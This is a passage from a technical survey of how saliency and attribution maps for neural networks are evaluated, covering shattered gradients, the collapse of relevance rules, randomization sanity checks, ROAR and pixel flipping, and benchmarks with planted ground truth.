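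Training doesn't remove the underlying possibility, however, because a ReLU network's gradient can jump at every boundary between linear regions. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a 2014 result that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, but only polynomially with width. A small construction shows how. The function

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes ten hidden layers of two units each. Every application doubles the number of straight pieces, so the final function has 1,024 of them, with slopes that alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. A single hidden layer with the same 20 units could produce at most 21 pieces.

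At x = 0.3, this network outputs 0.8, and gradient times input attributes −307.2 to the input and 308 to the biases. At x = 0.301, the output is 0.224, and the attributions are 308.2 to the input and −308 to the biases. Each pair sums to the output, up to rounding, but neither is useful for judging how much x contributed.

That is a worst case, and nobody has to train such a network. Still, Sixt and Landgraf regard small linear regions as the more general problem behind noisy gradients.

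### Why relevance rules damp negative terms

Advocates of relevance rules cite shattered gradients as a reason not to rely on the gradient. Sixt and Landgraf report that Montavon and colleagues, in their 2019 overview of LRP, argue that a network's output is generally accurate while "the gradient of the function is noisy". The basic relevance rule equals gradient times input, so it has the same noise. The γ and z⁺ rules reduce this noise by shrinking or dropping negative contributions.

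A two-unit example shows how relevance can grow with depth even when its total is conserved. Suppose each unit sends 1.5 times its relevance to the unit directly below and −0.5 times its relevance to the other one. The fractions sum to 1, so every layer conserves the total. If the first unit at the top starts with a relevance of 1 and the second with 0, five such layers produce relevances of 16.5 and −15.5. The total is still 1, but a change of just over 6 percent in either value could reverse its sign.

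If all fractions lie between 0 and 1, the amounts never cancel, and no unit can receive more than the output started with. The z⁺ rule always keeps the fractions in this range in every layer, and the γ rule comes closer to doing so as γ grows.

The benefit has a drawback even without the effects of depth. In the network with 1,024 pieces, the gradient is noisy because the function itself rises and falls that often, so a less noisy map would have to describe something other than the local slope.

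### What happens when no fraction is negative

Changing the fractions to 0.6 and 0.4 removes the cancellation but creates the opposite problem. The matrix has columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), each showing how one unit divides its relevance. The table shows how a relevance of 1 propagates from either top unit.

| Layers passed | Starting at the first unit | Starting at the second unit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
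| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.008 |
| 4 | (0.5008, 0.4992) | (0.4992, 0.5008) | 0.0016 |
| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) | 0.00032 |

The gap between the two top units' maps shrinks by a factor of five in each layer. If those units were the scores for "cat" and "dog", their maps would match to three decimal places after five layers. With the earlier fractions of 1.5 and −0.5, the gap instead doubles in each layer and reaches 32 after five layers.

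Sixt and colleagues prove a general version. Take an endless sequence of matrices without negative entries that settles toward a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of the sequence converges to a matrix of rank one, which has the form cγᵀ for two fixed columns of numbers c and γ. Multiplying it by any starting relevance v gives

(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv) · c

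Since γᵀv is a single number, the choice of v can only rescale c or flip its sign. Software usually normalizes a map before displaying it, which removes the scale. The pattern c comes mainly from the layers nearest the input, where the backward pass ends.

The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of the first matrix are arrows with no negative components, so they all lie within a right angle of each other and span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix produces mixtures of these arrows, which all lie inside the cone. The cone therefore cannot widen, and under the stated conditions it narrows to a single line.

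The conditions exclude matrices that don't mix anything, such as one that passes each unit's relevance to a single unit below. A 1 × 1 convolution mixes channels but not positions, so the collapse happens separately at each position. Convolutions with overlapping 3 × 3 windows also mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than a fully connected layer.

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, so its relevance to a real network depends on how fast the matrix product converges. Sixt and colleagues simulated the convergence by multiplying random non-negative matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product all pointed in the same direction to within rounding error, even when half the matrix entries were zero.

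### Which methods collapse in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested trained networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10. They used 200 images for each.

Their most direct test replaces the relevance at a high layer with two sets of random numbers in turn and sends each back toward the input. It then measures the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The similarity was at least 0.99 for most of the modified rules. In the six-layer network, the median for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999, so the collapse doesn't require a very deep network.

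Another test compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how alike two images look that equals 1 when they are identical. The collapsing methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z⁺ rule's maps for the two animals were almost indistinguishable. With both maps scaled to the range from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them summed to 0.000371 (the L1 norm).

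| Method | Collapsed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺ rule, deep Taylor decomposition | Yes | No negative fractions, so the theorem applies |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes | The negative terms are too weak to prevent it (observed, not proved) |
| αβ rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Partly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 | Stronger negative terms, but noisier maps |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, more slowly | Observed, with only a partial theoretical explanation |
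| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, rectified gradient | Yes | They block signals between layers, which the theorem doesn't cover |
| Basic relevance rule | No | Equals gradient times input, whose matrices have entries of both signs |
| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative contributions feed into each other |

To separate signal from noise, PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by a pattern estimated from the training data.

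DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for the explanation. Its implementation tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but negative weights move contributions from one group to the other. Sixt and colleagues removed these transfers, which left two separate chains of matrices. The positive chain contains only non-negative matrices, and the negative chain contains only non-positive ones, any two of which have a non-negative product. This version of DeepLIFT collapsed, as the theorem predicts.

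The interaction between positive and negative values therefore protects a method from the collapse. Conserving relevance is not enough, since the z⁺ rule conserves it perfectly and still collapses. Integrated gradients avoids the collapse because it averages ordinary gradients, and methods that only change the input and rerun the network have no backward product that could collapse.

Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few people had noticed the collapse. Nobody knows the correct map, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. Most standard test images also show only one object, so nobody compares the maps for two classes. They add that the collapse may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, small local features predict the disease, and no other part of the scan provides evidence against it.

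### Randomizing the parameters

The best-known check for this kind of failure, which predates the theorem, comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The paper replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input one layer or block at a time, and compares the new map with the original after each step. If the map hardly changes even when all the weights are random, it cannot explain what the network learned.

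The largest experiment ran in 17 steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. A separate test used small networks for classifying handwritten digits and clothing, each trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. A map for such a network should differ from the map for a network trained on the real labels.

Some methods failed both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compare these methods to edge detectors, which mark sharp transitions in an image without using any model or training data. The results can look like a convincing explanation because people expect the evidence to be at an object's edges.

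They also show how an untrained convolutional network can produce edges in a gradient map. In a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding gates are open. The gradient is constant in a uniform area because the gates all match. At an edge, the gates differ, so the edge appears in the map whatever the filter is.

Gradient times input also keeps some of the image's structure, even though its backward product doesn't collapse, because it multiplies by the input. For a linear model with random weights, the gradient is white noise, but integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input, gives a noisy copy of the image.

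Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that randomizing the network's weights didn't change guided backpropagation's maps at all. Sixt and colleagues got different maps and confirmed that a bug in the original implementation had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction. The weights of the higher layers don't affect the maps, but randomizing the lower layers distorts them. Even with every weight randomized, the map still looks much like the input, as the analysis by Nie and colleagues would predict.

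The correction therefore changes the claim but not the conclusion about higher layers. Sixt and colleagues extended the test to the z⁺ rule, deep Taylor decomposition and the other collapsing methods, and these failed it too. For the z⁺ rule, randomizing the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of the whole map but changed little else, as expected from a rank-one matrix, which lets only the map's sign and scale change.

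### Objections to the randomization test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a map should depend on the parameters. Five of the six researchers had helped introduce LRP. The team has two main objections to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the parameters are randomized.

One is that noise gets an excellent score. The formula for SSIM contains the factor

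(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have an expected covariance of zero, which makes the factor tiny. A method that returned random numbers and ignored the network would therefore look highly sensitive to it. Shattered gradients resemble noise, so the test favours methods based on the gradient.

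The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no choice of weights above them can make that patch matter. Binder and colleagues prove that strong activations are also likely to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units connect to a new unit through random weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times those in the other. If the strong group raises the new unit's pre-activation, the probability that the weak group raises it even more is at most about 3%.

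Skip connections preserve even more. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network. LRP can separate the relevance that goes through the skip connection from the part that goes through the layer's weights. Only the part through the weights changed, and it was the smaller of the two.

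Binder and colleagues also point out that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do poorly on the randomization test but clearly beat the gradient in tests that blur the highest-ranked parts of an image. They conclude that the randomization test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

Their criticism of the ranking seems right, but the case against the z⁺ rule never depended on the ranking. The cat and spaniel maps came from the same network, photograph and activations, and only the class changed. The test with random relevance vectors doesn't alter the network either, and it doesn't use SSIM.

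Other critics found that results depend on the setup. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps without their signs, but Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note in which integrated gradients passes the test when the signs are kept. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructs tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well in a modified version of the test, so the choice of task can produce some of the failures. But *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that methods that leave the gradient unmodified are sensitive to the parameters, and finds the same for DeepLIFT.

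### Revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) try to repair the test in two ways. To deal with noise, their smooth version averages the maps from 50 slightly altered copies of each image before the comparison. It also randomizes the layers from the input upward, so that the random layers never receive input from trained layers below them.

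Averaging made gradient-based methods look considerably worse, as Binder and colleagues would expect, and hardly affected guided backpropagation or the z⁺ rule. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. On these figures, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, though averaging may leave some noise behind.

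Their efficient version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions in a map into bins and computes the entropy, E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attributions in bin i. Entropy is high if the values are spread over many bins. The score is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

(E_after − E_before) / E_before

A method that always returns noise scores near zero here because its maps already have high entropy. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best. Even with every layer randomized, no method's maps became as disordered as random attributions.

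These revisions fix defects, but they make the test less useful for detecting a collapse. A collapsed map still depends on the layers near the input. If those layers are random from the first step, or if the test uses only a fully random network, the map can change a great deal and the method can pass, even though the map doesn't depend on any layer near the output. Detecting a collapse requires changing something near the output while keeping the layers near the input fixed, and changing the class is the cleanest way to do that.

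### Mixed rules as a remedy

If non-negative fractions cause the collapse, one can use signed fractions in some layers. The mixture by Kohlbrenner and colleagues uses them in the fully connected layers.

This helps only partly on VGG-16. Sixt and colleagues found that the relevance stays sensitive to its starting point throughout the fully connected layers, but starts to collapse when it reaches the convolutional layers. The collapse is mostly local because convolutions mix distant positions slowly. The upper layers can still determine the amount and sign of each region's relevance, but not the pattern within the region.

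Suppose an image has two regions of two pixels each, and the lower layers always divide relevance 7 to 3 in the left region and 2 to 8 in the right one. The upper layers send 4 to the left and −1 to the right for "cat", and the reverse for "dog":

| Class | Left region | Right region |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2.8, 1.2) | (−0.2, −0.8) |
| Dog | (−0.7, −0.3) | (0.8, 3.2) |

The two maps look very different, and each highlights the correct region for its class. However, the ratios within a region are the same for both classes, so a user could tell where the evidence for "cat" is but not whether the network relied on the ears or the whiskers.

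On ResNet-50, the mixture doesn't solve the problem. This network averages over all positions just above the last convolutional layer, so the backward pass sends the same signal to each position, and the upper layers can't weight one region more than another. The last convolutional layers also work on a grid of only 7 × 7 positions, where a few 3 × 3 windows are enough to mix the signal across the whole grid.

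Binder and colleagues used a more gradual mixture on VGG-16, with the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the γ rule in the convolutional ones. They lowered γ layer by layer from 1 to 0.01, so negative terms never disappear entirely and the theorem doesn't apply. After they randomized everything above layer 12, the maps still showed the outline of a fish, the fingers holding it and the flagstick on a golf green. They consider this correct because the trained lower layers still respond to those shapes. Sixt and colleagues took similar leftovers in the other mixture's maps as a sign that the upper layers have too little influence. Both effects could be present, and seeing a fish outline in a map isn't enough to tell them apart.

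Another group of remedies compares classes. Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and one for all the others, then subtracts the second from the first. In the two-unit example, that would turn (0.50016, 0.49984) and (0.49984, 0.50016) into (0.00032, −0.00032), which looks like a strong contrast after rescaling. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction leaves the collapse in place. A related method changes only the final layer's rule, and they expect its maps to become independent of the class again if the network has more fully connected layers.

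*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) has the labels compete for each pixel. With plain LRP, the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of VGG-16 were given random weights, and the competition removed much of it. The competition had a similar effect on gradient times input. The backward signal does not collapse in that method, so the competition must be removing image structure there that comes from multiplying by the input. Passing this randomization test is therefore not evidence that a method has fixed the collapse.

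### Paths that change while the map does not

Randomization can also change how a backward pass routes relevance without changing the map much. *Playing the Network Backward* tests this with its game, in which every path from the output toward the input has a probability. Write P(π) and Q(π) for the probability of path π before and after randomization. The Hellinger distance between the two distributions is

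H = √(1 − Σ √(P(π) Q(π)))

where the sum runs over all paths. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. The sum can be computed layer by layer, so one backward pass is enough.

As the researchers randomized a network from the output downward, H rose sharply with the first layer they randomized and then levelled off near its value for fully random networks. That value is slightly below 1 because some paths stop early at units that are closed in both networks. Among paths that reach the input, H is almost exactly 1.

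The maps kept more of their structure. On VGG-16, the ε rule's maps for the fully randomized network had a rank correlation of 0.341 with the originals. On a vision transformer, the αβ rule's maps had a correlation of 0.454, the highest of any method tested on it. For individual images, H was almost unrelated to how similar the maps were, with rank correlations between −0.19 and 0.19.

The two-unit example shows how this can happen. Suppose randomization swaps the fractions 0.6 and 0.4 in all five layers. If the signal starts at the first unit, the map changes from (0.50016, 0.49984) to (0.49984, 0.50016), a difference too small to see. But every step now sends the larger fraction to the other unit, and H is 0.31. With fifteen layers, H rises to 0.51, while the difference between the maps shrinks to about three parts in a hundred billion.

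So the backward calculation does use the upper layers' parameters, but the information disappears when the paths are summed at the pixels. The researchers' measure shows where this loss occurs but doesn't correct it, and they accept that the maps still fail the original test.

A large H is also easy to obtain. The path probabilities come directly from the weights and activations, and small differences accumulate over the layers, so almost any substantial change to a deep network will change the path distribution. H is therefore sensitive to changes in the calculation, but a large H is weak evidence that a heatmap is trustworthy. The heatmap shows only the sums, which in the example are nearly the same before and after the swap.

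## Tests that remove inputs or plant the answer

A map can depend on the network's weights and on the class and still highlight the wrong inputs. Researchers test for this with removal tests, which replace the inputs that a map ranks highest and measure how much the network's output or accuracy drops. Other tests use tasks built so that researchers know in advance which inputs matter.

### Pixel flipping

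Pixel flipping is a deletion test like the one used earlier on the pathwise method. It replaces an image's pixels, highest-ranked first, and plots the class score after each step. A smaller area under the curve is better.

A network needs a value for every pixel, so the test must replace the pixels it removes with something, such as black or the image's mean colour. This choice can determine which method scores best. The table shows the example network's successive outputs when the test starts at (2, 1) and replaces both inputs with 0 or with 1.

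| Fill-in value | Replacing x₁ first | Replacing x₂ first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 4, 0 (area 3.25) | 5, 2, 0 (area 2.25) |
| 1 | 5, 4, 4 (area 4.25) | 5, 5, 4 (area 4.75) |

The fill-in value changes which method the test favours, even when the network and the maps stay the same. With 0, replacing x₂ first is better, which favours gradient times input and the Shapley value. With 1, replacing x₁ first is better, which favours the z⁺ rule.

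The fill-in value works like a reference input. Integrated gradients gives (2, 3) with the reference (0, 0) and (1, 0) with the reference (1, 1), so each version ranks the inputs correctly when the fill-in value matches its own reference and incorrectly when it matches the other. A test that fills in black can therefore favour methods that use a black reference.

Removal also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the example network had been trained only on inputs with x₁ greater than x₂, all of which left h₃ closed. A closed unit gets no gradient, so training would have left the weights of h₃ at their random starting values. Setting x₁ to zero opens h₃, and the output falls to 4. Without h₃ it would fall to 2, and the two orders of removal would tie. The test result would then depend on weights that training never adjusted.

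Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because they were so different from the images it was trained on.

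### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour. Separate runs replace 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times and take the average.

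A better map should produce a larger drop in accuracy. Two controls, a random ranking and a standard edge filter, do not use the network. The full experiment covered 18 attribution methods and three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than the random ranking. Taking the variance of the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, or averaging the squares of those maps, did far better. Plain averaging, as in SmoothGrad, did worse than a single map.

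Other studies found similar weaknesses on a smaller scale. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when pixels were selected for removal using integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP, retrained networks on CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values with DeepLIFT's multipliers. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result for integrated gradients and concludes that methods still need to be benchmarked even if they satisfy axioms such as completeness.

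### What retraining measures

These results may be less damaging than they look, because ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. In the earlier example, the network computes y = x₁ on data where x₂ always equals x₁, so a correct map gives everything to x₁. If ROAR removes x₁, the new network learns to use x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the correct map gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, so they test removing several different percentages of the inputs.

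Hooker and colleagues also demonstrated a related problem on artificial data. Each example has 16 features, and the label depends on a hidden number z. Four features contain z mixed with noise, and the other twelve contain only noise. All 16 features share most of this noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the twelve noise features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained, accuracy held steady until the twelve noise features were gone, which showed that the ranking was bad.

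But the original model did use the noise features. They reveal the shared noise, so a least-squares fit will normally weight them to subtract it from the other four. Removing them damages that model, but a retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with each other. The ranking was therefore wrong about which features carry information about z, but the quick fall in accuracy correctly showed that the original model depended on the top-ranked features.

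*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction, describing ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features. Srinivas and Fleuret add that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, because if a map traces a bird exactly, the blanked-out region is still bird-shaped.

The smoothness of a map also affects how well it does on these tests. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 experiment, Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, did slightly better than the paper's own method. The difference largely disappeared after the researchers smoothed their maps.

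Song, Cha and Seo (2023) turn this into a general objection in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing a map without using the network or the data cannot add information about the network. Yet such processing often improved the ROAR score. Blurrier maps tended to score better on three image datasets, and the same pattern appeared in ROAD, a later variant of the test.

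This is likely because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Removing pixels according to a speckled map leaves enough neighbours for a new network to fill the gaps, whereas following a blurry map removes whole patches. Gradient maps are speckled, so part of their poor performance may come from their texture rather than from ranking the wrong parts of the image highly. But the random ranking is just as scattered, so failing to beat it still counts against them.

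### Questions about coloured shapes

Researchers can score a map without removing anything if they plant the answer. Arras, Osman and Samek built a large test of this kind in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). It pairs computer-generated scenes of simple solids with questions about them, such as the colour of a particular cube. The program that draws each scene can also mark exactly which pixels belong to the objects the question is about. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones.

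Two scores measure how well a relevance map matches the marked pixels. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the marked pixels. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that are marked, where K is the number of marked pixels.

The z⁺ rule did particularly well, although Sixt and colleagues had found that its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers. Arras and colleagues suggested that this problem might mainly affect very deep networks, but Sixt and colleagues observed it in a six-layer network, which counts against that explanation.

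Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment to see how both findings could be true. They trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of questions correctly, close to the original's 93.3%. They compared 1,000 of the z⁺ rule's maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer of the same kind, and with maps for a different question about the same scene. Changing the answer made no visible difference to the maps, but changing the question moved the highlighted region.

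The network's design explains the difference. Its convolutional layers reduce the scene to an 8 × 8 grid, and the next layers process all 64 × 64 pairs of grid positions, each with an encoding of the question attached. A new question therefore changes the activations well below the output, and the z⁺ rule's fractions change with them. The choice of answer enters only at the top, and the rule does not carry that information down to the lower layers.

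If the question is what colour the cube is, the maps for "red" and "blue" should both highlight the cube, because the evidence for either answer is there. Highlighting the same place therefore doesn't prove that the maps fail. But Sixt and Landgraf point out that the map would stay the same even if someone altered the final layers so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube". The high score on CLEVR-XAI is good evidence that the z⁺ rule finds the object the question is about, but it gives no evidence that the rule explains the answer.

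### A system with known equations

A planted answer is harder to define when the inputs interact. The correct attributions for the example network are still in dispute, even though we know everything about the network. To handle this, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate correct answer for each kind of method.

They use the Lorenz-63 system, a famous simple model of chaos from weather science. Its state consists of three numbers that change over time according to

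dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A ReLU network with three hidden layers learned to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. Its typical error was 0.67% on a normalized scale. Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also calculate how the true future state responds to a small change in the present one. From this true derivative they built three references:

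- The derivative itself is the reference for the gradient.
- The derivative multiplied by the current state is the reference for gradient times input and the relevance rules.
- The derivative averaged along a line from the mean state, multiplied by the distance from that state, is the reference for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

At 500 states, attribution sizes from every method except the z⁺ rule correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for another kind of method. Signs were less informative, agreeing with the matching reference in at least 90% of cases and with the wrong one in 65% to 76%. A researcher who checked a correct Shapley value against the true derivative could therefore wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

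The choice of relevance rule affected the attributions even in a network this small. The ε rule's attributions had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. Switching one layer to the z⁺ rule reduced the correlation to 0.68.

For the gradient, the comparison tests the network more than the method, because backpropagation computes the network's gradient exactly. Any gap between that gradient and the true derivative is an error in what the network learned. Most methods were furthest from the true derivative where small changes in the state grow at similar rates in every direction. The network's forecasts tended to be better there, though the correlation was weak (0.23).

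Higgs and colleagues explain this by the shape of the system, whose states trace out two lobes. Within a lobe, nearby states stay close together, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well. In the corridor between the lobes, small differences grow quickly, mostly in one direction, and the network had learned that direction. Part of the pattern may come from the measure of agreement, which compares directions, because high agreement is easier to reach when one direction dominates.

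The comparison also avoids unnatural inputs, which are a severe problem in physical systems. Temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another, so replacing only one can produce an atmospheric state that could not exist. Higgs and colleagues suggest that removal tests in Earth science should change physically linked variables together.

### A simulated gene network

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated cells with 128 genes and fixed in advance which genes regulate which others. They then trained a transformer-based model to predict how the cells respond when one gene is disturbed. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much the disturbed gene's activity contributed to the prediction for every other gene, and compared these contributions with the true regulatory links.

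The relevance scores identified direct links better than chance (p = 0.001). To estimate chance, the researchers randomly rewired the true network 999 times, keeping each gene's number of incoming and outgoing links. The scores did not recover whether a link raises or lowers the target's activity, or the total effect including indirect links. Differences measured directly in the simulated cells recovered the links much better, so the data contained the information needed to find them.

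It is unclear how much of the failure is due to the attributions. The model's average error over all genes was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from always predicting the average response. If the model never learned a link, a faithful attribution method shouldn't find it.

A further experiment shows how an easy control can make a planted-answer test misleading. The researchers imagined an analyst who knows the true links only for the six genes that respond most strongly to each disturbance. The relevance scores clearly beat randomly chosen targets and shuffled disturbances, so an analyst who used only those controls would have reported a success. But the scores did not significantly beat the rewired networks, because they had picked out genes that respond strongly without telling direct targets from the rest.

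### The 2026 comparison on photographs

A benchmark in *Playing the Network Backward* applies pixel flipping and a location test to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. It uses 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, with the outline of each object marked by hand. The researchers chose each method's settings using 50 other photographs.

In the table, "on object" is the share of a map's total absolute attribution that falls inside the outline (higher is better). "Flipping" is the average class score while the test replaces roughly the first 20% of pixels with the mean value (lower is better). Flipping scores are comparable only within one network. The table uses the settings that did best on location.

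| Method | VGG-16, on object | VGG-16, flipping | ResNet-50, on object | ResNet-50, flipping | ViT-B/16, on object | ViT-B/16, flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.522 | 10.96 | 0.481 | 5.91 | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 11.89 | 0.510 | 5.83 | 0.458 | 7.93 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.542 | 9.32 | 0.543 | 5.29 | – | – |
| ε rule | 0.613 | 8.61 | 0.603 | 5.14 | 0.592 | 6.88 |
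| γ rule | 0.601 | 10.07 | 0.711 | 4.53 | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.559 | 12.82 | 0.558 | 5.81 | 0.565 | 7.50 |
| Routing game | 0.685 | 9.64 | 0.719 | 4.70 | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The routing game, the paper's αβ rule with an adjustable temperature, puts the largest share on the object in all three networks. However, the ε rule has the best flipping score on VGG-16, the γ rule on ResNet-50, and AttnLRP, a relevance method for transformers, on ViT-B/16, where it scored 6.43. The pattern held on 2,743 samples from another dataset, Pascal VOC, where the routing game kept its settings and the other tunable methods were retuned.

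The same trade-off appears within the routing game. On ViT-B/16, a temperature of 0.3 puts 72% of the attribution on the object and gives a flipping score of 7.64. Raising the temperature to 0.7 improves the flipping score to 6.97 but reduces the share on the object to 56%.

The two tests can disagree because the outline marks what a person calls the object, and the network may have used other parts of the image. A map that copied the outline would score a perfect 1 for any network, including one that recognized boats by the water around them. The researchers acknowledge that concentrating a map on the object can remove evidence outside the outline that the network used.

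The details of a test can change which method ranks first. The pointing game measures only whether the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object, and KernelSHAP had the highest hit rates on ViT-B/16 (96.1%) and ResNet-50 (96.5%). But KernelSHAP gives one value to each of about 80 regions of the image, so its top "pixel" is a whole region, and the test counts a hit if any part of that region touches the object. When the researchers drew a single pixel from the top region on ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP no longer ranked first.

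In pixel flipping on VGG-16, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients both did worse than the plain gradient. KernelSHAP should have had an advantage, because it estimates the effect of replacing regions with the image's mean, and the test also fills in a mean value. Integrated gradients used a black image as its reference, and the mismatch with the fill-in value may have hurt it, but the benchmark didn't include a mean-coloured reference.

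The shape of the removed pieces may explain KernelSHAP's result. The benchmark computes a second removal score by replacing patches of 39 × 39 pixels, and on VGG-16 KernelSHAP does better than the gradient on this score (6.14 against 6.47, where lower is better). The reversal is larger for Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM scores worse than the gradient when the test removes individual pixels (12.47 against 10.96) and better when it removes patches (5.64 against 6.47). The order reverses in the same way on ResNet-50.

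Flipping individual pixels seems to give better scores to speckled maps, possibly because scattered grey dots disrupt a network more than a few blank patches do. ROAR, by contrast, gives better scores to blurry maps. The patch score also covers the whole removal, while the pixel score stops at 20%, so the shape of the removed pieces may not be the only reason the two scores differ.

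## The same computation in transformers and language models

Fixing the gates of a ReLU network leaves a linear function but ignores how the inputs set those gates. The same choice of whether to fix the gates arises in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. It matters more there because transformers have more kinds of gate, and most of these vary continuously with the input.

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector of numbers. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them, and the running sum is known as the residual stream. Three operations differ from those of a plain ReLU network:

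- Smooth gates. Many feed-forward layers use the GELU function, which multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Some models also multiply two computed signals together, so that each acts as a gate for the other.
- Normalization. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a vector's components and divides them by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.
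- Attention. An attention head moves information between tokens. Its output at token j is yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, where the weights pᵢⱼ are positive and sum to 1. A softmax computes them from scores, and each score compares a "query" vector from token j with a "key" vector from token i.

### Why the totals no longer match

In a bias-free ReLU network, doubling the input doubles the output, which is why gradient-times-input attributions add up to the output. Transformers add operations that don't scale this way. Normalization gives the same output when its input doubles, so its attributions add up to zero. A product of two signals quadruples when both double, so its attributions add up to twice the output. In attention, doubling the input also changes the attention weights.

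| Operation | Output | Gradient times input | With the gate fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU at z = 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.841 |
| RMSNorm of (7, 1), first component | 1.4 | 0.028 − 0.028 = 0 | 1.4 + 0 = 1.4 |
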